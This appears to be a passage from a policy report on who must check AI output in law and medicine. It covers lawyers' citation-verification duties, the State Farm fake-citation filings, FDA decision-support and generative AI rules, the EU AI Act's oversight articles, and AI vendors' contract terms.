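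SB 574 adds a stricter rule for court papers, which may not contain any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes an earlier version that required *the* responsible attorney to read and verify each citation. The final wording, "an attorney", seems to let one responsible lawyer check for the whole team, though a paralegal's check would not be enough.

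California lawyers will therefore have a firm duty to check every citation they file and a flexible duty to check everything else. The firm duty seems about right for fabricated cases, which are quick to look up. Wrong inferences and omissions fall under the flexible duty, which is less helpful because "reasonable steps" could mean rereading a whole deposition or skimming the summary.

### The firm's share

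ABA Formal Opinion 512 also covers **supervision**. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on how the firm may use generative AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff meet their professional duties. Supervisors must also train them in the tools they use. The California guidance extends this training to tools that work with little human direction. It also tells junior lawyers to refuse instructions to use AI in ways that would break the rules.

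A partner can violate these duties without knowing about a particular false citation. Under the Model Rules, a partner is generally responsible for a colleague's misconduct only if the partner ordered it, approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. But a firm's managers have a separate duty to put reasonable safeguards in place, and they can breach it by having none.

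The advice on choosing tools is mostly about confidentiality. Rhode Island's guidance says lawyers should read a product's terms of use and privacy policy, and perhaps consult a technologist, to find out where client information goes. The confidentiality section of California's guidance warns that "generalized marketing assurances" are not enough. Neither document tells firms to measure how often a tool is wrong. The duty of competence leaves that largely to the individual lawyer, although the firm could test the tool once for everybody.

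The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, can act against firms as well as individuals, whereas most American states discipline only individual lawyers. The SRA's code for firms requires effective systems and controls, including a system for supervising clients' matters. Its code for individuals requires competent service and makes supervisors accountable for the work they supervise. These general duties cover the use of AI but don't specifically require a check of each output.

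In May 2025, the SRA approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help people recover small unpaid debts. The SRA said the system would not propose case law, where the regulator considered the risk of false output high, and would need the client's approval before taking a step. Named solicitors remained accountable for the system's output. If the system can't suggest cases, nobody has to check for invented ones, but a client who approves a letter may not be able to spot a legal mistake in it.

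### The State Farm filings

A mistaken belief about an AI tool caused trouble in a Los Angeles lawsuit in August 2026. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, who lost her home after a fire and failed repairs, had sued her insurer State Farm, her contractor and others. Her lawyers discovered that State Farm's motions cited cases that did not exist. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* describes what the lawyers on both sides then told the court.

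Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, confirmed seven nonexistent citations across eight filings, along with some wrong case titles and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. She had used an AI tool called Irys and wrote that she had wrongly believed it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and included an internal citation check. Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, said he had not known that she used AI but accepted full responsibility. He told the court that the firm, Musick, Peeler & Garrett, had updated its AI policy, but he gave no specifics. The firm later filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

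Brinsa looked up Irys's current documentation for *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. Irys offers case search through the free archive CourtListener and a separate Cite Check function that confirms whether a case exists, whether the citation is accurate and whether the case is still good law. The company also advertises that users don't need Westlaw. The current documentation doesn't establish which features Robinson had or what her screen showed. But if checking was a separate function then too, a lawyer could have produced a draft full of well-formatted citations without running it.

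The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an earlier mistake like Robinson's. In *Cassata*, a junior lawyer filed an AI-generated argument without confirming it. Her supervisor said he believed the firm had recently bought an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw.

A duty to understand the tool would have required Robinson to know which database it searched, whether anything had checked the citations in *this* document, and what the check covered, but not how the model worked. If the screen didn't show what she needed to know, she might have found it in the manual or got it from the vendor. A careful lawyer would assume that no check had run unless she could see a result for each citation. Without those results, she would have to open the cases.

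Opinion 512's sliding scale lets lawyers check less when their experience gives them a reasonable basis for trusting a tool, but her mistaken belief that the tool was connected to Westlaw was not a reasonable basis. Even a real connection would not have been enough, since Westlaw's own AI tool has produced false statements of law. The duty of candor required her to review the citations regardless, and searching for seven case names would have exposed the problem in minutes.

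The firm could have prevented the misunderstanding more easily than she could. Whoever managed its subscriptions presumably knew whether Irys was connected to Westlaw. The firm could have given all its lawyers a short list of approved tools, with what each one searches and checks. Clients can ask for such a list too. A State Farm spokesperson said the company expects outside counsel to confirm the accuracy of all filings, but did not answer when CalMatters asked whether it looks into firms' AI policies before hiring them.

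### Who pays for the checking?

Checking uses up some of the time the tool saves. Suppose a research memo takes five hours without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes getting a draft and then ten minutes checking each of the 18 cases it cites. That takes three and a quarter hours in total, which saves about a third of the time, compared with 95% if the lawyer skipped the checks.

Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for the time she spends entering information into the tool and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she saved. California, Florida and Rhode Island take the same basic position. The lawyer in the example could bill three and a quarter hours if she checked the cases, but only 15 minutes if she didn't. Lawyers who bill by the hour are therefore paid for checking, although a client may object to paying for three hours of it on a draft that took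 15 minutes.

By contrast, a flat fee discourages checking, because every hour of it cuts into the lawyer's profit and the client can't see whether she did it. The ABA committee warned that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster. A lawyer who checks thoroughly has a better case for keeping the fee up, because checking uses some of the time AI saves on drafting. The Colorado Bar Association's AI task force has nonetheless recommended flat or fixed fees for suitable work, reserving hourly and value-based pricing for work that depends on judgment. If firms base those flat fees on drafting time alone, the fees won't cover verification.

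Firms also have to pay most of the cost of the tools themselves. The California guidance treats subscriptions for general office use as overhead, which a firm may not bill separately. A firm may pass on the cost of a specialized tool for a particular matter if the fee agreement says so, but any markup needs the client's informed written consent. Under both the ABA opinion and Rhode Island's guidelines, lawyers generally can't charge for learning to use a tool unless the client asked for it. So a lawyer usually can't bill for the time she spends finding out what her research software checks.

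## What must makers of medical AI prove, and what is left to the clinician?

Medical software often gets more scrutiny than legal research tools, which law firms can buy without any regulator having examined them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat disease. The maker of such software may have to give the FDA evidence of how well it works before selling it. But Congress has exempted some clinical decision support software, partly on the condition that clinicians can examine the basis of its recommendations. For exempt products, Congress expected clinicians to do the checking instead of the FDA.

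### Decision support that is not a device

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers software whose maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
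2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

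The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker may meet the criteria in some other way.

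The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software uses. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is a device. Software that reads CT scans is also a device, even if a radiologist can easily catch its mistakes by looking at the scan to see whether the shadow it marked is really there. Software that gives an oncologist a ranked list of drugs can be exempt, even though she may have no quick way to tell whether the order is right.

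Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers can't use the exemption, because the third criterion covers only professionals. Under the fourth criterion, *independent review*, a product is exempt only if the professional can check its recommendations.

### What the clinician must be able to see

The FDA recommends four steps for meeting the independent review criterion. One of its examples is software that applies practice guidelines to a patient's record and lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease.

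The maker first states the **intended use**, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients. The kidney software is intended for non-urgent decisions by professionals with enough time and training to understand the guidelines.

The maker's instructions should then explain in plain language what patient data the software needs as **inputs**, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they have to be. A clinician who knows that the kidney software uses laboratory results from the record can check whether the latest result is out of date.

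The maker should also explain the algorithm's **development and validation** in plain language. It should summarize the method, which might be an expert panel, a statistical model or "AI/ML techniques". It should describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the patients resemble their own, and whether the developers tested the algorithm on data they had not used to build it. It should also give the results of clinical studies and name any patient groups in whom the algorithm's performance varied widely or was not tested.

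Finally, the output should cover the individual patient, including **unknowns** such as missing or corrupted data. The kidney software shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment and whether any expected information was missing. These details can help a clinician notice that the software has applied a guideline to a patient the guideline excludes, which she would struggle to catch from the recommendation alone.

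These steps suit software that follows a written guideline better than they suit a language model. The FDA doesn't explain how a clinician-facing chatbot could meet the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes this point, though it also calls the guidance silent on AI and overlooks the phrase "AI/ML techniques". A chatbot could show the clinician the guideline passages it retrieved, but an account of how developers trained the model would not explain why it recommended one drug for a particular patient. The model's own explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer.

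In another FDA example, machine-learning software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA would treat the software as a device because the clinician can't tell which information from the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A maker could fix the first two problems with better documentation. The third is harder to fix because even the developers of a large neural network may not know which variables mattered.

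### Two ranked lists

In two examples that look almost the same, the FDA counts a product that ranks treatments for depression as a device, but not one that ranks chemotherapy drugs. Each product uses a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, and ranks approved treatments.

| What the clinician gets | Chemotherapy list (not a device) | Depression list (a device) |
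|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Yes | Yes |
| The patient data that the software considers | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the clinical studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the drug labeling | Yes | No |

The chemotherapy software also explains how its maker selected the studies and summarizes how strong each one is, for example by showing how many patients it included and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random.

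The two examples do not compare the accuracy of the rankings. If the maker of the depression software added the missing reports, matches and warnings, it could sell the same ranking without FDA review. That makes sense if clinicians use the added material. If the chemotherapy list rested on 12 studies and each report took 20 minutes to read carefully, reading them all would take four hours for one patient.

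An oncologist is more likely to read the warnings and perhaps the two studies that best match her patient. That could alert her to a drug that is dangerous for this patient or a trial that excluded similar people, but not to a relevant study that the software had left out.

### Why urgent decisions don't qualify

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the independent review criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. The 2022 guidance had placed this limit under the third criterion, where critics said the statute did not support it. The January 29 correction removed a leftover reference to the limit from that criterion.

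The agency justifies the limit by citing automation bias, which it argues gets worse in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. A clinician in a hurry will then rely mainly on the software, and the statute requires that the maker not intend such reliance.

Software that searches patient records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The poorly performing sepsis model in Sánchez's review would probably count as one. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can go unregulated, but it becomes a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. As Covington points out, the FDA hasn't given a general definition of "time-critical", so makers have to work from examples like these.

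Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, criticizes the FDA's reasoning because the agency's only cited source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and because doctors make urgent decisions throughout their working lives. The FDA could cite better evidence, but experience with urgent decisions doesn't show that doctors can also examine a program's reasoning in the time available. The consequence for makers is also mild. They can still sell software for emergencies, but the FDA can demand proof that it works.

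A bigger weakness is that the FDA considers how urgent the patient's condition is but not how busy the clinician is. In its examples of exempt software, where decisions are not urgent, the agency expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. But a doctor with 15 minutes per appointment may have no more time to read a study about depression than an emergency doctor has to read one about stroke.

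### When the software recommends only one option

The FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of options. In 2022 the agency therefore expected a list of options even where only one made medical sense. The 2026 guidance keeps this reading of the statute but applies *enforcement discretion*, meaning the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

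One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another program drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnosis based on guidelines. A professional should review, revise and finalize the draft. If the program analyzed the image itself, it would be a device.

A single recommendation changes what the clinician has to do, though forcing makers to pad the list with bad options would not help anyone. If the screen shows three antibiotics, she must choose among them, and a wrong first option may stand out beside a better second one, but she can accept a lone recommendation with a click. By showing only one, the maker has also decided, in effect, that no other option is appropriate. That is a clinical judgment someone ought to check, and Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define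 how developers should make it.

### A check that nobody has to measure

The independent review criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let clinicians do, so a product can meet it even if no clinician ever opens the underlying studies. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Such a test might show that clinicians can find and understand the evidence, but it would not show how often they look for it on a busy ward, and neither the statute nor the guidance requires anyone to measure that.

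The exemption doesn't require clinicians to do the review either. The FDA regulates products and their makers and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. A clinician who accepts an exempt recommendation doesn't vouch for it to the FDA, as a lawyer who files a brief in Florida personally vouches that the authorities it cites exist. But whether or not the software is exempt, she has a duty to check under professional rules and the *standard of care*, the conduct that courts expect of a reasonable professional when they judge negligence.

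The maker of exempt software generally decides whether its product qualifies without applying to the FDA first, though the agency can later disagree. The exemption doesn't require hospitals to check whether clinicians review the evidence behind a recommendation, but a hospital could get some idea from its own systems, for instance by counting how often clinicians open the evidence before accepting the recommendation.

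### What the maker of a regulated device must show

When software is a device, its maker has to do more, and how much more depends on the risk. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers can sell most Class I devices without prior review. For most Class II devices, the maker has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is comparably safe and effective. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through a process called De Novo. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker has to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials.

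For many products, then, proving that the product works means showing that it compares well with an older one. Makers of exempt software have to prove much less to the FDA. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but this requirement doesn't cover exempt software because it is not a device.

One group of Class II software products marks suspicious areas on mammograms, chest X-rays and other images for the radiologist to consider. Federal regulations require the maker to provide evidence about the algorithm and to show that people read the images better with the software when they follow its instructions. The maker of the exempt chemotherapy list faces no comparable requirement, although the list's exemption depends on what a person can do with it.

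The same regulations state that this software is not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review. In the labeling, the maker must describe the intended patients and users, how to read images with the software, how it performed in testing and when it may fail, such as when image quality is poor. The radiologist then has to notice when a patient or image falls outside those limits. She also has to decide whether each marked area matters and examine the unmarked areas, because she can't use a miss rate in the labeling, such as 10 cancers in every 100, to work out which unmarked scans contain cancer.

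Some devices leave much less to the clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician having to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The clinic has to select suitable patients, take usable photographs and act on the result by referring the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the screening in 12 months.

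The maker of IDx-DR had to show that its results could be relied on without a second reading. About one in eight patients with the disease still got a negative result, and the clinician who received it usually had no independent way to recognize the mistake. The FDA accepted this known error rate instead of assuming that primary care staff would catch each error.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

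Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because one product may answer an almost unlimited range of questions and give different answers to similar ones. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes on its website as neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposed no policy changes in the paper, set no expectations for evidence and left open whether it would need new legal powers. It took comments until October 19.

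The FDA's discussion paper covers only products that are devices, but the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper therefore doesn't settle whether a clinician-facing chatbot can use the exemption.

After the paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. But Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies seek FDA clearance, describes UpDoc's product, cleared in December 2025, as a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The disagreement may be about definitions, because Innolitics also describes the product as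 a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

The FDA's proposed grid would rate software's risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score, through directing someone toward an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high, even though the software takes no action itself. Autonomous software that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below autonomous software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

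The FDA would consider more than the wording of an answer. An output can direct the user even if it avoids "should" and "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and drift into instructions. A disclaimer asking the user to check the output doesn't give her the means to check it.

The FDA's request for public input on generative AI devices puts more emphasis on **recognizing errors** than the guidance on decision support does. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports the agency's concern that false output may look authentic. The FDA suggests that software for patients may be riskier than software for professionals, because patients may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer.

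Professionals can face the same difficulty. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how to treat tools used by generalists instead of specialists. A family doctor may miss a mistake about a rare heart condition that a cardiologist would catch. The FDA also singles out functions that measure something, process a signal or analyze a laboratory sample, because users may be unable to judge the output independently. If software reports a potassium level of 4.0 when the true value is 6.5, a clinician cannot tell from the number alone that it is wrong.

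This is a better starting point than a professional license and access to the evidence, because the test is whether a particular user could recognize a particular kind of error. If the FDA applied the same test to decision support, the exempt chemotherapy list might keep its exemption for oncologists but lose it for general practitioners. The January guidance goes partway by requiring the maker to name the intended user and provide information that such a user can understand, but it doesn't require evidence that the user can spot a wrong recommendation.

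**Competency assessment** is based on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. Examiners can't test a doctor on every case she might meet, so they test a range of abilities and then watch her work under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar two-part approach, which would evaluate the finished product as patients and clinicians would use it, not just the underlying language model.

In the first part, benchmarking, the maker would run large numbers of tests outside clinical care. The tests could cover ten areas, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, medical knowledge, calculation and performance across groups of patients. Innolitics reports that false confidence about disputed or outdated information would count as a safety failure. That should help users, who need some sign of which answers to check more closely. The communication area includes automation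 bias, so a maker might have to test whether its product's phrasing encourages too much trust. Products that carry out several steps on their own might have to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

For the second part, clinical confirmation, the maker might test the product on old patient records, run it alongside real care while hiding the output from clinicians, have it talk to actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, or run a prospective clinical study. The choice would depend on the risk, and the FDA would not always require a clinical study.

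Tests on old records, or with the output hidden from clinicians, can show how often the software is wrong but not how often a clinician would catch its errors, since no clinician acts on the answer. If the FDA let a maker rely on these tests alone while the product's instructions still depended on a professional's review, the agency would again be assuming that the review works without anyone having measured it. A study of clinicians using the product would test the software and the clinician together, as the rules for image-marking software already require.

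The FDA is considering whether to accept less certainty about a product's benefits and risks at approval if the maker monitors it closely after sale. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and look for declining performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do part of this work, and recognizes that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

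Sampling by independent clinicians could catch what the treating clinician misses. A reviewer who reads 500 answers can see, for example, that the product keeps making the same mistake about kidney doses. But monitoring finds a problem only after patients have been exposed to it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has suggested this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency is trying something similar in a pilot program called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorization. The participants include a company whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, according to MedTech Dive.

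Monitoring also matters because a product can change without its maker doing anything. Many medical products will run on a general-purpose model that another company may update at any time. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. The device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

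### Europe's AI Act

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that clinicians can independently review. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions normally falls into Class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor (a *notified body*) must examine it before sale. The chemotherapy list that is exempt from FDA review would probably need this assessment in Europe.

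Most AI medical devices also fall under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act because they need a notified body, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Those rules apply in addition to device law, and three articles of the Act deal directly with human checking.

**Article 13** requires the provider, here the manufacturer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The FDA expects similar information under independent review, but in the United States providing it helps exempt a product from assessment, while in Europe the manufacturer must provide it and also pass the assessment.

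Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. Article 14, like the American statute, is mostly about what the design *enables* people to do. It requires an actual check only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In that case, two competent people must generally verify the match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act doesn't require a second person, or even a recorded check by one person, before a doctor acts on an AI recommendation.

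Under **Article 26**, the hospital or clinic, as deployer, must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, suspend use if the system appears dangerous, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

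The word "support" in Article 26 could matter a great deal, because a hospital that names a radiologist as the overseer but gives her no time to look at the scans has arguably not supported her. American device law puts no comparable duty on a hospital using exempt software. Article 26 doesn't specify how much time is enough or require the hospital to measure how many errors its overseers catch. The logs may help the hospital measure this if they record when clinicians accept or reject a recommendation.

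These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules for medical devices, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, wanted the AI requirements for medical technology placed only in device law, but legislators kept the devices under both the Act and device law.

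The manufacturer's share of the duties could still shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as particular requirements of the AI Act, so that product law can apply instead. The published text allows this for Articles 13 and 14, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. It does not list Article 26, so the hospital's duties would remain. Parts of Article 13 are an obvious candidate for replacement because device law already requires instructions for use. Article 14 should be harder to replace because device law has no provision that names automation bias. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

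Providers and deployers have already had a duty since February 2025 to address their staff's *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. The original text required measures to ensure, as far as possible, that staff had a sufficient level. The 2026 version requires measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, but not a guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

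Products already on sale may avoid the high-risk rules for years. Under the published EU text, a system on the market before August 2, 2028, comes under those rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception also covers further units of the same type and model. If a manufacturer starts selling a scan reader in 2027 and doesn't change its design, a private hospital could buy one in 2030 without Article 13 or 14 applying to the manufacturer, or Article 26 to the hospital. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. This deadline may cover systems for some public hospitals.

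## What do vendors promise, and what do their terms leave to the user?

Device law makes some manufacturers prove that their products work before selling them. For most other AI tools, including the ones lawyers use, the vendor's obligations to the customer depend largely on a contract the vendor wrote.

These contracts often form a chain. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models to companies that build products on them. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. If a software company builds a legal research tool on Claude and sells it to a law firm, the lawyer who uses the tool must read the cited cases to check its output.

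### The main terms

Vendors often revise their terms, so the dates matter. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for checking whether output is accurate. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found that the version dated January 1, 2026, still caps what a customer can recover at 12 months of payments. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, also took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms date from June 17, 2025, and ConductAtlas found them unchanged in October 2026. Google's general terms date from May 5, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *No Reliance on Services for Professional Advice*.

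The table also covers each vendor's *indemnity*, a promise to pay for certain claims that outsiders bring against the customer.

| Terms | Who must evaluate output | Warranty of accuracy | Cap on vendor's liability | Vendor's indemnity | Limits on professional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Customer | None; the service must match its documentation | 12 months' payments | Intellectual property claims | No licensed advice tools without a professional; no high-stakes action without human review |
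| OpenAI, individuals | User | None | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None | No legal or medical decisions about a person |
| Anthropic, business | Customer | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | A qualified person must review advice to individuals |
| Google, general | User, whom Google tells not to rely on the services for professional advice | None | Differs between versions | Intellectual property claims, for cloud customers | Human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions |

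ConductAtlas recorded a liability cap of $200 in one version of Google's terms and $500 or 125% of the past year's fees in another, probably because Google uses different terms in different regions.

Microsoft's consumer terms follow the same pattern. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services as they stood in November 2025, including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Two people coded each set of terms separately, then settled their differences with an adjudicator. No company assured users that its output was accurate, and all six disclaimed warranties, even for paying users. None clearly described what its service does, so a dissatisfied user would have trouble showing that the service had failed to do it.

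OpenAI goes a little further in its business warranty, promising that the service will work broadly as its documentation describes. A customer might therefore have a claim if an advertised function were missing. But OpenAI states in the same agreement that it does not guarantee the accuracy of the output.

### Who pays when the output is wrong?

Suppose a hospital pays OpenAI $300,000 a year and then has to pay a patient $4 million for an injury that resulted from a false output. To recover anything under the contract, the hospital would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, and OpenAI made none about accuracy. If the hospital won, it could generally collect no more than $300,000 unless it proved gross negligence or willful misconduct.

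Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must also cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to "Customer Content", which on a natural reading includes output as well as the customer's input. The cap doesn't apply to this obligation, so if the patient sued OpenAI directly, OpenAI could ask the hospital to pay, however large the award.

Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims against it over their inputs or over use that breaks its usage policy, again without a cap. But that policy requires a qualified person to review certain legal and medical recommendations, so a firm that skipped the review could have to pay what a court ordered Anthropic to pay, as well as its own losses.

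These limits bind the customer who accepted them. Product liability law determines whether an injured patient, who never agreed to them, can sue the vendor.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud will defend paying business customers against claims that AI output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Microsoft has made commercial customers a similar copyright promise since 2023. None of these indemnities would pay a sanction for a fabricated citation. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that such promises have exceptions and generally don't cover free versions.

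Careful checking can weaken the customer's protection against copyright claims. The output indemnity in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, does not apply where "Output was modified". A lawyer who corrects a draft, as her professional rules require, has modified it. Read literally, the exception would remove her firm's protection even if she hadn't touched the copied passage. Anthropic's wording is fairer, because it excludes a claim only to the extent that the customer's changes caused it. OpenAI also withdraws the indemnity if the customer ignored relevant citation or safety features, which gives users a reason to look at them.

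### Rules for professional use

The vendors also impose verification duties. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026. Before anyone delivers a "High-risk AI Recommendation" to an individual or acts on it, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, plus any license the law requires, and remains responsible for accuracy. The individual must also be told clearly that AI helped produce the advice.

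These requirements probably don't apply to a lawyer who asks Claude to research a point and then writes her own letter, because Anthropic excludes internal research and drafting that is not the final recommendation. If Claude writes the advice and she sends it to a tenant facing eviction, she must review it and tell the tenant that she used AI. The requirements cover legal advice to individuals, so they would not apply to a letter to a company. They would also apply to a doctor who uses Claude to recommend a dose or interpret a patient's test results.

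This duty is broader than the one in Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update*, which required review only for output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy is also stricter than some professional rules. New York's courts, for example, let lawyers file AI-assisted papers without saying so, but under the policy a New York lawyer who has Claude prepare a document for an individual client to file must tell the client that AI was used.

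Anthropic can suspend users who break the policy, but it would struggle to detect a missing review. It can see what a user typed and what Claude answered, but not whether a lawyer read the answer carefully or forwarded it unread. Anthropic also doesn't define "meaningfully".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include law and medicine, and the actions include submissions, so an AI agent may not file a motion that no human has reviewed. OpenAI also bars companies from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This wording is aimed at people who build tools for others, whereas the 2025 version prohibited the "provision" of such advice, which left unclear whether someone asking ChatGPT about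 her own lease was breaking the rules.

*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that people could still ask ChatGPT for legal and medical advice after OpenAI introduced these restrictions in 2025. The firm saw the change as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for the answers. Google also tells people not to rely on its services for medical or legal advice. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so the warning is now standard text that few people are likely to notice.

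The type of account a professional uses can matter more than whether she checks the output. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as making a medical decision. A doctor who uses her personal ChatGPT account to help choose a patient's drug would break that term even if she checked every word. Her hospital can avoid the problem by giving staff a business account, but only if it knows what they are using.

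OpenAI also makes users responsible for what its agents do. Its service terms require users of Dots, its personal agents, to set clear limits and supervise the agents in proportion to the possible consequences, which includes reviewing their actions and messages. A lawyer whose agent sends 200 emails overnight would have to read them all or decide that the stakes don't require it.

### ChatGPT for Healthcare

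OpenAI sells hospitals a version of its chatbot called ChatGPT for Healthcare. In its service terms, OpenAI tells users that they "should always verify" the information and use independent judgment about a patient "without relying primarily or solely on the output". It also forbids them to use the chatbot to analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.

This wording closely follows the American exemption for decision support software, but copying its language is not enough to qualify, because telling a clinician to verify an answer doesn't give her the evidence she needs to check it.

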